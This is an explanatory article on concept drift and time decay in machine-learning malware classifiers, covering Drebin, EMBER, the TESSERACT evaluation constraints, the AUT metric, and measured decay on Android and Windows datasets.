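# Concept Drift and Adaptive Evasion in Machine-Learning Malware Classifiers

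## How does a malware classifier work, and what is concept drift?

Malware is software that harms or exploits the people whose devices run it, such as ransomware that encrypts their files or a phone app that secretly sends text messages to expensive numbers. Software that is not malicious is called goodware. Antivirus products have traditionally recognised malware by signatures, which are patterns that analysts derive from known malicious files. A machine-learning malware classifier automates much of this work. Its developers collect many files already labelled as malware or goodware, and a training algorithm finds which properties of a file tend to go with each label. The resulting model then classifies files that nobody has labelled yet. Researchers have built such classifiers for Windows programs since at least 2001.

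A malware classifier is trained on past files and relies on new files resembling them, which they do only up to a point. Operating systems gain new functions, developers adopt new tools, and malware authors write new programs and rework old ones, sometimes specifically to evade detection. Such change is called concept drift when it makes the classifier's past training fit new files less well. The resulting drop in measured performance is called time decay.

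### From a file to a verdict

The first step, feature extraction, turns each file into a fixed-length list of numbers that the model can process. Static features come from reading the file without running it. Dynamic features come from running it and recording its behaviour, such as the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system. Static analysis takes little compute and can detect a malicious file before it runs, but it can miss malicious code that a program disguises or fetches later. Research on drift repeatedly uses two static designs, one for Android and one for Windows.

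*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Every Android app contains a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the access it requests. Drebin takes four sets of features from the manifest: requested hardware, requested permissions, the app's components, and the system events it listens for. Four more come from the app's code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions those calls use, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct item found across the whole collection of apps becomes one feature, about 545,000 in all. Each app is represented as a list of about 545,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature it has. Nearly all the entries are 0.

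The model is a linear support vector machine. Training gives each feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ, chosen so that the boundary between malware and goodware leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The score of an app *x* is just the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

f(x) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all features *s* in *x*

Drebin labels an app as malware if its score f(x) exceeds a threshold *t*. FakeInstaller, a malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour and usually an origin), hides in copies of popular apps and sends costly text messages. Its five strongest features have average weights of 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, which together add 3.55 to the score. At least three of them concern text messaging. This scoring method also explains Drebin's mistakes. Harmless apps that send messages and read sensitive data can score too high, while Gappusin,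 a family that mostly downloads other malware, has so few features indicative of malware that Drebin often missed it.

The Windows example starts with *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. Five of its eight feature groups describe the file's structure: its header fields, the functions it imports from libraries, the functions it exports, its sections, and general facts such as its size. The other three ignore structure and summarise the raw bytes, how random the bytes are in different parts of the file, and the readable text. There is no fixed list of possible function names, so a technique called feature hashing assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots. Each program is represented by 2,351 numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version of the format, which has 2,568.

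Anderson and Roth trained a model on these numbers with LightGBM, a software library for gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of branching yes-or-no tests on single numbers, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf that holds a small positive or negative value. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the values from its 100 trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Unlike Drebin's sum, this kind of model can account for combinations of features, so one property may count against a file only when another is present. However, an analyst can't read a feature's contribution from a single weight.

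A malware classifier gives each file a score and flags the file if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold affects both recall, or the true positive rate, which is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of goodware that it wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model reached a recall of about 93% at a false positive rate below 0.1%. A lower threshold raised recall above 98% while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. On newer files, the LightGBM model of Joyce and colleagues reached a recall of 94.48% at a 1% false positive rate. This lower recall doesn't show that the technique got worse, because the two test sets differ in what they count as malware.

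### Where the labels come from

Nobody can examine a million files by hand, so researchers mostly use VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's result. Researchers must then convert the number of detections, such as 34 out of 72, into a label. They usually label a file as malware if it reaches a minimum number of detections, label it as goodware if it has none, and discard anything in between.

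The minimum number of detections varies. Arp and colleagues required two from ten selected scanners, and also removed adware, which they placed between malware and harmless software. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a study of Android classifiers, required four and left out the roughly 9% of apps that fell between the two classes. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, followed the same rule. *MH-1M* (2025), another large Android dataset, also recommends four, after comparing classifiers trained on labels with minimums from one to eight. In that comparison, a higher minimum made the labels more certain but reduced recall. Anderson and Roth counted files as malware only if more than 40 engines had flagged them. They fairly called the result a relatively "easy" dataset, since any classifier scores better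 on a test that leaves out the doubtful files.

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year. Engines often changed their verdicts, and more than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Labeling a file malicious when a minimum number of engines flagged it smoothed out these changes well, provided the minimum was sensible. A minimum of one was too low, but 50 of the 93 papers whose method Zhu and colleagues could identify had used it. Some engines also gave nearly identical verdicts or appeared to follow others, so five detections may represent fewer than five independent verdicts. Joyce and colleagues therefore count only engines with no known business or data-sharing ties to each other, and require five detections.

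Zero detections is weaker evidence than it looks. Joyce and colleagues accept a file as goodware only if a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance still finds nothing, and they collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later earned a malicious label. (The wait for a trustworthy verdict, the label delay, also limits how quickly anyone can retrain a detector.)

The labelling rule can affect the reported results because it determines which malware enters a dataset. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) tests this on Android data. In one dataset the effect was small: minimums of 2 and 15 votes produced time-averaged scores of 0.45 and 0.50, against 0.46 with the original labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. VirusTotal also changes its set of engines over time, so the accuracy of the labels used to measure drift can change too. According to *Maat*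 (2020), the minimum that gives the most accurate labels now may not do so later, and there is no standard procedure for interpreting the votes.

### Counting the errors

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class of file in isolation. A user who sees an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the flagged file is really malware. That is precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. With TP for malware correctly flagged, FP for goodware wrongly flagged and FN for malware missed:

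precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Precision depends not only on the detector but also on how common malware is among the files it scans. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and scans 10,000 files.

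| Malware among the 10,000 files | Malware flagged | Goodware flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 9,000 (90%) | 8,100 | 10 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same detector. More than half of its alarms are false when 1% of the samples are malware, but almost none are when 90% are. Kan and colleagues produced this effect with real classifiers by gradually removing goodware from their test set. Recall stayed the same, while precision and F1 rose.

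Which row is realistic depends on the setting. For Android, Kan and colleagues gathered estimates ranging from about 6% malware in industry telemetry to 16.3% in AndroZoo, a large research archive of apps, and settled on 10%. In some other settings, such as records of program downloads, malware is the majority. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but got about 37% malware, so F1 scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly, even for the same detector.

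The tolerable error rate also depends on where a classifier is used. Arp and colleagues considered a 1% false positive rate acceptable because the average American smartphone in 2012 held 41 apps, so that rate would produce less than one false alarm per phone. A company that scans millions of files could not tolerate that rate, and Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need one below 0.1%.

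### What drifts

A classifier learns from a sample of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a file's features and *y* is its correct label. Three probabilities describe the population the sample comes from. P(x) is how common each kind of file is, P(y) is the share of files in each class, and P(y|x) is the probability that a file with features *x* is malware. Any of them can change after training.

A new malware family changes P(x). Its programs steal or extort much as older ones did and are still clearly malware, but their features were rare in the model's training data. Arp and colleagues simulated this by withholding one family at a time from Drebin's training data, and Drebin detected the missing family poorly. Putting ten of its samples back raised average detection by more than 25 percent, largely because members of a family are often the same app with slight modifications.

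P(y) changes when, for example, a criminal campaign floods app stores with copies of known malware, or when a store removes malware and the malicious share drops. The files in each class look the same as before, but precision still changes, as in the table.

A change in P(y|x) means that the same features now call for a different label. For example, antivirus companies might tolerate an advertising component one year and flag it as adware the next. The apps that contain it have not changed, but a model trained on the old labels now misclassifies them.

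In practice, these changes seldom occur separately. If malware becomes rarer while each class keeps its typical features, P(y|x) must change too. For example, if a feature pattern is ten times as common in malware as in goodware, a file with that pattern has about a 53% probability of being malicious when 10% of files are malware, but about 9% when 1% are.

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, reserve the term for a change over time in what counts as malware. They use "covariate shift" when P(x) changes but P(y) does not, and "domain shift" when both change, with P(y|x) fixed in either case. Kan and colleagues use "concept drift" for any departure of the incoming data from the training data. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) use it in essentially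 the same way in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, and add that drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. In this broader sense, drift does not always cause decay, because new files may look quite unlike the old ones and still fall on the correct side of the model's boundary, leaving recall unchanged.

### Drift without an opponent, and evasion

Much of this change happens for reasons unrelated to detectors. A new Android version adds system functions that both goodware and malware start to call, or a criminal group adds a feature because it earns money. Evasion, by contrast, is a change someone makes to a malicious file so that a detector will classify it as harmless. The difference matters in practice because only evasion involves an opponent who can respond to a retrained model.

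It is hard to tell the two apart in collected data. A dataset typically records a file's features, a date and the antivirus votes, none of which shows why the file was changed. Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that attackers modify malware both to change what it does and to avoid detection, and a single new version may do both. Obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, is not proof of evasion, because legitimate companies also scramble their code to protect it from copying. Even an attempt at evasion may have been aimed at a commercial antivirus product and have shifted a research classifier's features only by accident. Haque and colleagues name the adaptive strategies of malware authors as the most significant cause of drift, ahead of developer habits and Android updates. They base that ranking on earlier literature, and features, dates and votes alone could hardly settle it.

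Dates are also imprecise. Researchers generally don't know when a malicious program was created, so they use the date of collection or last modification, and the file may have circulated for some time before that. Relying on engine votes also hides the most informative cases, because a dataset that does so will list as goodware any malware that no engine detects. Joyce and colleagues provide rare examples in 6,315 files that every engine missed at first but that were detected later. Their records don't establish whether the files' creators had planned this or the files were merely new.

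## How should a detector be tested over time?

The most common way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled files, train on most of them and test on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the files at random into k equal parts (ten, for example), test on each part in turn after training on the others, and average the scores. This method assumes that all the files come from one unchanging population, so that a random part is a fair sample of the files the detector will have to classify next. Malware changes over time, so the average score is usually higher than the detector's score on new files would be.

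### Why random splits inflate the score

One cause is that a random split scatters the members of a malware family, which are often near copies of each other, across all ten parts. Even if a family has only three files in the collection, a test file from that family has about a 99% chance of having at least one relative in the training set. When a new family appears after a detector is deployed, its first files have no relatives in the training data.

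The other cause is training on files newer than the test files. A random split of apps from 2014 to 2018 puts some files from 2018 in the training set and some from 2015 in the test set. The model then learns about system functions that did not exist in 2015 and malware families that nobody had seen, which no detector could have done at the time.

Training on information that would not be available in practice is a form of "data snooping", and it is widespread. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 papers on malware and other topics from the four leading security conferences. The problem was fully present in 57% of them, and at least partly present in 73%. Some leaks are easy to overlook, such as selecting features based on the whole collection, including the test files. Kan and colleagues avoided this by selecting Drebin's 10,000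 most useful features using only data from the training year.

Cross-validation is still useful as a baseline for measuring time decay, because it estimates how well a detector would do if nothing changed.

### Three constraints on a fair test

TESSERACT turned these concerns into explicit rules. The original 2019 study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, and Kan and colleagues extended it to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Malware makes up about 10% of the apps overall and between 8% and 12% in every month. In the realistic setting, the detector trains on apps from 2014 and classifies those from 2015 to 2018 without any update.

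Kan and colleagues tested two detectors. One was Drebin. The other was DeepDrebin, which feeds Drebin's features to a neural network in place of the linear model. These are their F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and testing:

| Test design | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test files both older and newer than the training files | 0.64 | 0.62 |
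| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All training files older, classes from the same periods | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The first constraint is that all training must precede all testing:

time(*s*) < time(*t*), for every training file *s* and every test file *t*

Ignoring the order of time produces the top row, where both detectors look almost ready to use. Restoring it lowers Drebin's score by 0.38 and DeepDrebin's by 0.48. Testing on a mixture of older and newer files gives a score in between, because a model that has seen one version of an old family will probably recognise its earlier versions. An antivirus company may well want to know whether its new model still catches old threats, but that is a separate question from how well the model will detect new ones.

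Some of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from a smaller and narrower training set rather than leakage. The cross-validated models trained on about 233,000 apps from five years, while the time-consistent ones trained on fewer than 60,000 from a single year. The length of the test matters as well. The 2019 study that Kan and colleagues extended looked only two years ahead, and Drebin scored 0.91 under cross-validation and 0.58 in the time-consistent test.

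DeepDrebin's F1 score of 0.36 also needs some caution, because error counts elsewhere in the extended study imply a score of about 0.43. Kan and colleagues count 13,180 missed malicious apps and 4,711 false alarms for DeepDrebin over the four test years, which included roughly 20,000 malicious apps. The same calculation for Drebin gives 0.45, close to the 0.47 in the table. DeepDrebin's two scores may come from different training runs, but both are far below 0.84.

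The second constraint is that the malware and goodware in each test period, usually a month, must date from the same window. If a researcher combines an old malware archive with freshly downloaded goodware, a system function that Android added in between will appear only in the goodware. The model can then use that function as a near-perfect sign that an app is harmless, although it indicates only the app's age.

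In the 2019 study, this mistake raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 and that of MaMaDroid, which models the calls between functions, from 0.32 to 0.65. But on the extended data, it lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged. A plausible reason is that a shortcut based on dates helps only while the same difference in dates separates the two classes in the test files, and hurts once it no longer does. Either way, the score doesn't measure how well the detector recognises malware.

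The third constraint is that the share of malware in the test files, δ, should be close to the estimated share in the real world, σ̂:

δ ≈ σ̂

For Android, Kan and colleagues set σ̂ at 10%. The constraint does not fix the malware share in the training files, since developers may train on whatever mixture works best.

Breaking this rule by testing on too much malware can make a weak detector look excellent, even when the dates are in order. In the 2019 study, MaMaDroid's time-consistent F1 was 0.96 with 90% malware in both training and testing, and 0.32 with 10%. But a program that flagged every file in the 90% test would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, and so an F1 of 0.95. In the extended study, Drebin and DeepDrebin reached 0.80 and 0.84 with 90% malware, which is much higher than the scores in the table but lower than the score from flagging everything.

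The three constraints cover files and their dates, but not when the labels became known. If a file's label takes a year to settle, nobody training a detector in the month the file appeared could have used that label. A test can therefore put all its files in the right order and still train the model on better labels than a real developer would have had.

### Area under time

A time-aware test yields a series of scores, one per period, and a series is awkward to compare with another series. TESSERACT condenses it into the area under time, or AUT. If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score in period *k*, and there are *N* periods, then:

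AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, which equals the area of the trapezoid under the line joining them. Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a detector with a perfect score in every period gets 1. The notation gives the metric and the length of the test, so AUT(F1, 48m) is the average of monthly F1 over 48 months.

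Suppose a detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Averaging each pair of neighbouring months gives 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and the mean of these three values is the AUT, 0.65.

Each monthly score should count only that month's files. Researchers sometimes plot a running total instead, in which the score for month 12 covers everything since month 1. That gives a smoother curve, but early successes hide later failures. Kan and colleagues advise against reporting a running total alone.

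### What the average hides

An AUT of 0.65 could also come from a detector that scored 0.65 every month, or from one that climbed from 0.50 to 0.80. AUT also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20 have a plain average of 0.65 but an AUT of 0.70, so a drop in the last period lowers AUT less than the same drop in the middle of the test. The last month probably matters most to someone deciding whether to keep using the detector.

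In the extended study, Drebin and DeepDrebin have almost the same AUT for F1 over 48 months, 0.50 and 0.49, but Drebin was ahead in the first half-year and DeepDrebin in the second year. Drebin's average F1 over successive three-month windows ranged from 0.75 to 0.14, with a partial recovery in between. A detector can recover without an update if older kinds of malware return or newer kinds resemble its training data. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend computing AUT over shorter windows as well.

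The length of the test can also change which detector looks best. The 2019 study used 24 months of test data, reported an AUT of 0.64 for the neural network and 0.58 for Drebin, and concluded that the neural network resisted time decay better. That advantage disappeared with four years of test data. AUT values are comparable only when they cover the same data and period.

AUT gives every month equal weight, no matter how few apps it contains. The archive behind TESSERACT collected fewer apps at the end of 2016, leaving fewer than 1,000 in each of those months. At 10% malware, a monthly F1 score depends on fewer than 100 malicious apps, so a few of them can change it noticeably.

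The choice of metric matters at least as much. Over the same 48 months, Drebin's AUT is 0.75 for precision, 0.39 for recall and 0.50 for F1. Most of what it flagged was malware, but it missed most of the malware. Readers can't see this difference in papers that report only the AUT for F1.

F1 can also improve when a detector changes in ways its users would reject. Kan and colleagues adjusted the share of malware in Drebin's training data to get the best F1 and settled on 55%. This raised AUT over 48 months from 0.50 to 0.51, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053, or from about 1.8% to about 6.7% of the goodware tested.

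A developer sets the detection threshold once, on past data, to keep the false positive rate below some limit. As goodware changes, the same threshold may produce more false positives, and the F1 score does not show whether the rate is still below the limit. Choosing a new threshold after seeing the test results would hide this problem. Arp and colleagues list this as a pitfall because it lets the test files influence the detector's settings. It is sounder to set the threshold on the last months of the training period, keep it fixed, and report recall and the false positive rate for each test month alongside the F1 score.

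### Two fair tests that disagree

Following TESSERACT's constraints may not be enough to make results realistic, though for several years it seemed to be. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two well-known Android datasets that satisfy all three constraints, using the same years from each. One was APIGraph, and the other was Transcendent, which consists of the same 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used. Five detectors, built on quite different features and models, all did better on APIGraph. Averaged over four one-year tests, Drebin had an AUT of 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent, while HCC, the most recent of the five, had 0.90 and 0.71.

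Much of the explanation appears to be where the apps came from. Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware came from Google Play, while most of its malware came from VirusShare, an archive of malicious files, so a model can do well by recognising an app's source. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on goodware from Google Play and malware from other app markets. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on a test set with the same composition, but only 0.08 when the test malware came from Google Play and the goodware from elsewhere.

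Arp and colleagues found that a detector's scores can be inflated when the harmless and malicious apps come from different sources. Drebin reached an F1 of 0.970 on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. When the malware also came from Google Play, F1 fell to 0.886 and recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. TESSERACT's constraints miss this kind of error because the dates and the share of malware can both be right even when the two classes come from different sources.

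Apps from different markets differ even when each market supplies both classes, so mixing markets doesn't solve the problem. Drebin scored 0.78 when trained and tested on Google Play apps, but the same model scored 0.27 on apps from other markets. Chow and colleagues recommend drawing malware and goodware from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

The number of antivirus detections required to label an app as malware has a similar indirect effect. APIGraph required 15 and Transcendent required 4. In samples from AndroZoo, the source of Transcendent's apps, raising the minimum from 4 to 15 hardly changed which families carried over from year to year. But it cut the available malware from 44% of the archive's total to 14%, and a larger share of what remained came from a few sources such as VirusShare.

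The first constraint depends entirely on dates, which are also a weak point. Kan and colleagues used the date on which an app's main code file was last modified. They checked it against the date of first submission to VirusTotal for 25,000 apps and found that the two always matched. Chow and colleagues also found the two dates close together, but argued that both show roughly when the app was built, while a detector's users are exposed only once the app is published.

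They approximated the publication date by the date on which AndroZoo collected the app. For Google Play, the typical delay between the two was only five days. They then trained the five detectors on Transcendent's apps from 2016 and tested them on those from 2017 and 2018, once with the apps sorted by modification date and once by collection date. Performance was stable under the modification-date order, but under the collection-date order all five detectors decayed visibly during 2017 and early 2018. Apps with old modification dates also kept arriving in the archive for years afterwards, so a researcher who samples "apps from 2014" today gets a different mixture of families from one who did so in 2018. Sorting by modification date can therefore put apps into the training set that nobody had yet found at the time, which is the leak the first constraint is meant to prevent.

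The choice of training year can determine which detector scores higher, an effect Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. They trained on each year in turn and tested on the following one. On the Transcendent dataset, Drebin's AUT for the four tests was 0.69, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.64, and DeepDrebin's was 0.66, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.82, so each detector won twice. Testing only on the third split would have shown a large advantage for Drebin, and testing only on the fourth would have shown one for DeepDrebin.

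They propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several splits, a pair they call A-AUT. Drebin's mean is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.06, DeepDrebin's is 0.68 with 0.11, and HCC's is 0.71 with 0.07. HCC has the highest mean, but its lead of 0.01 over Drebin, a linear model from 2014, is much smaller than the variation between years. Four splits are also too few to estimate that variation well, and all four come from the same archive and five-year period.

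The same caution applies to newer work that respects all three TESSERACT constraints. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and penalizes wrong ones, and tested it on two datasets with two sets of features each. Without any updating or withheld verdicts, the detector beat the best conventional one by an average of 5.2 points of AUT on a 100-point scale. The differences on the four combinations were −3.7, +5.4, +8.6 and +10.5, so the conventional detector was still better on one of them.

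Some researchers make the test harder by using files that someone else collected. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes Windows experiments that used six public datasets in a common feature format. The researchers trained detectors on two of them, EMBER and BODMAS, and in a second configuration added a dataset of deliberately obfuscated files. They then tested the detectors on held-out files from the training collections and on data from outside them. Such a test can expose a model that has learned patterns specific to one collection, but it cannot show how much of any drop in performance is due to time, because the datasets also differ in their sources and labelling rules.

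### How much malware should a test contain?

The third constraint is the most disputed, because nobody knows the true share of malware precisely and some benchmarks deliberately use a different one. An even balance of malware and benign software, which Haque and colleagues sought for LAMDA, gives a model more malware to learn from and enough in each test month for a stable estimate of recall.

Balance leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but it raises precision and F1. If *r* is recall, *q* the false positive rate and π the share of malware, then:

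precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*q*)

Changing π can reverse the order of two detectors, as in this invented example:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 with 50% malware | F1 with 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Detector A would have a higher F1 score than B on a benchmark that is half malware. But B would be better for users who encounter malware in one file out of ten, at least if F1 reflects what they care about.

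Kan and colleagues advise researchers to reconsider the 10% figure for each setting. For Windows programs and PDF files, they found too little evidence to set a figure, so they kept the proportions of existing datasets. Their Windows data is 37% malware. They argue that the dataset's size and variety of sources make that share credible, but this is weak support, because the makers of a large and varied dataset can still choose any proportion of malware.

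A test that holds the share of malware near 10% in every month cannot show how a detector's precision would change if that share drifted.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the share of malware is chosen separately for training and testing. In their market experiments, Chow and colleagues trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps and, in most configurations, tested on sets with 10% malware. A benchmark's test set can contain any proportion of malware, provided that its makers publish recall and the false positive rate for each period. Readers can then put their own estimate of π into the formula and calculate the precision to expect, which they cannot do from a single F1 score or AUT.

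## How fast does a detector decay if it is never updated?

A frozen detector is trained once and never updated. Few companies would run one on purpose, but researchers freeze detectors to see how quickly past training loses its value. Some real systems come close. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes machines with limited internet access, where updating the model is expensive or impossible and the detector has to last until the next update arrives.

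Measured decay varies widely. One detector, trained mostly on Windows files, caught 94% of new malware in the three months after its training ended. An Android detector caught about 20% of malicious apps three years after training.

### Android apps from 2015 to 2018

In the extended TESSERACT study, where Drebin and DeepDrebin learned only from apps of 2014, Kan and colleagues measured these AUT values for F1 in each test year:

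| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Both detectors scored about 0.85 under cross-validation, so their scores had already dropped somewhat in the first year. Drebin's score fell most between the first and second years, and DeepDrebin's between the second and third. By the third year, both scores were below half their cross-validated values.

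Drebin's scores were equal in 2017 and 2018, but its performance had not settled at a floor. Its AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017. F1 began to recover after month 28, and the quarterly AUT reached 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 before falling to 0.14 in the fourth. DeepDrebin followed nearly the same path, from 0.23 to 0.52 to 0.13. Because the two models are quite different and neither was updated, their similar rise and fall suggests that the mixture of apps was changing.

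Most of the decline was in recall. Drebin's AUT for recall was 0.49 over the first two years and 0.39 over all four, which implies about 0.3 for the last two. Drebin also wrongly flagged more harmless apps, 596 in the first two years and 2,605 in the last two. The later period contained more apps, but the false positive rate also rose, from roughly 1% to a little over 2%, as calculated from the published error counts.

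### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

LAMDA covers a much longer period. Haque and colleagues drew its apps from AndroZoo for every year from 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which the archive had no valid entries. They extracted the same kinds of features as Drebin, about 9.69 million distinct ones, and kept the 4,561 that varied enough between apps to be useful.

They trained four models on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held back the last month of each year as a baseline. The baseline is not strictly a test on the future, because December 2013 comes before most of the training data from 2014. The later tests used apps from 2016 and 2017, and then from 2018 to 2025. Haque and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds and averaged over runs and years. LightGBM, the decision-tree method that Anderson and Roth used for EMBER, gave these results:

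| Test files | F1 | Malware missed | Goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector missed more malware over time without raising more false alarms. This kind of failure is hard to spot, because users notice false alarms but rarely notice malware that a detector has let through. The other three models, a neural network, a linear support vector machine and a second tree method, also missed between 64% and 70% of the malware from 2018 onwards. The choice of model mattered much less than the passage of time.

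The F1 averages for both later periods have standard deviations of around 28 points on a 100-point scale. The 2016–2017 average covers only two years, so a standard deviation that large means one year was far above the average and the other far below it. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between the two years, so F1 must have been near 0.87 in 2016 and near 0.32 in 2017. By the same reasoning, the detector missed about 20% of the malware in 2016 and about 80% in 2017. It lost around 10 points of F1 in its first two years and more than 50 in the next year.

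Performance then improved between 2019 and 2022, and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. This last drop deserves less weight because it is based on few malicious apps. LAMDA contains 41,648 from 2022 but only 7,892 from 2023, 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, because AndroZoo had few recent apps that met the labelling rule. Even if a detector caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025, a false positive rate of 1.3% on that year's 44,640 harmless apps would produce about 580 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.07. The average for 2018 to 2025 counts each year equally, so 2024 and 2025 make up a quarter of its weighting despite containing only 0.4% of the period's malware.

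The labels are also weakest around the time of the first collapse. When Haque and colleagues compared old and new VirusTotal results, 5.2% of the malicious apps from 2017 no longer had any detections and another 48% had fewer than before, compared with 0.05% and 1% for 2013. Mislabelled apps could explain some of the misses in 2017, but even if that entire 5.2% were harmless, the detector would still have missed most of the rest. Haque and colleagues also built ten versions of the dataset, one for each detection count from 4 to 13, keeping only the malware with exactly that count. LightGBM's F1 fell in all ten, from 0.69–0.86 on the baseline to 0.16–0.25 on apps from 2016 and 2017.

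### Do false alarms rise as well?

Haque and colleagues think the false positive rate stayed low because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. The model may instead have found fewer of the signs it had learned in new apps, and so flagged fewer apps, both harmless and malicious. The false positive rate halved, which fits this explanation at least as well.

Other Android results differ. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports a similar experiment that trained detectors on a balanced set of apps from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on apps from 2016 to 2019. Most of the detectors missed more malware and raised more false alarms, and the paper concludes from the upward trend in false alarms that goodware changes too. Drebin's false positive rate doubled in the TESSERACT data, which also suggests that goodware changes.

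Part of the disagreement may come from which features a model uses. LAMDA has a smaller version with fewer than 1,000 features. On the same apps, a support vector machine using this version flagged 5.8% of goodware in the baseline and 17.1% in 2016 and 2017, far more than with the larger feature set, while missing 46% of the malware instead of 56%. LAMDA's low false positive rates therefore depend on the feature set, and an operator shouldn't assume that a detector that is never updated will keep raising few false alarms.

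### Windows programs

Decay is mostly milder in the Windows results. Kan and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on EMBER files from the first three months of 2017 and tested it on files from the remaining 21 months of 2017 and 2018. The AUT for F1 was 0.80. Recall dropped markedly at the start of 2018, and F1 then stabilised at a lower level. The drop coincides with the start of a separate EMBER release, whose makers deliberately included malware that was harder to detect, so these data can't be used to separate the effect of that selection from a sudden change in malware.

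Yang's *BODMAS* dataset gives a cleaner view of decay over a single year. It contains 134,435 Windows programs, 57,293 of them malicious, that the security company Blue Hexagon collected between August 2019 and September 2020. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used the roughly 91,000 files for which they could also get records of the program's behaviour, about 55% of which were malware. As a baseline for their own system, they trained a decision-tree model on static features of files that had appeared by September 2019, set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it month by month until September 2020.

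F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. That looks like a modest loss, but F1 understates it, because more than half of the files were malware and the model raised very few false alarms. The share of malware it missed is more telling. Saul and colleagues give separate monthly miss rates for families that were in the training data and families that were not. Weighting the two by their share of each month's malware gives the overall rate:

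| Month | Malware missed |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5.2% |
| December 2019 | 2.1% |
| March 2020 | 4.9% |
| June 2020 | 5.0% |
| July 2020 | 10.3% |
| August 2020 | 14.8% |
| September 2020 | 17.1% |

The model's miss rate hardly changed for nine months, then more than tripled over the next three. A six-month test would have shown almost no decay. The data end in September 2020, so they don't show whether the miss rate kept rising or fell again, as it did for Drebin.

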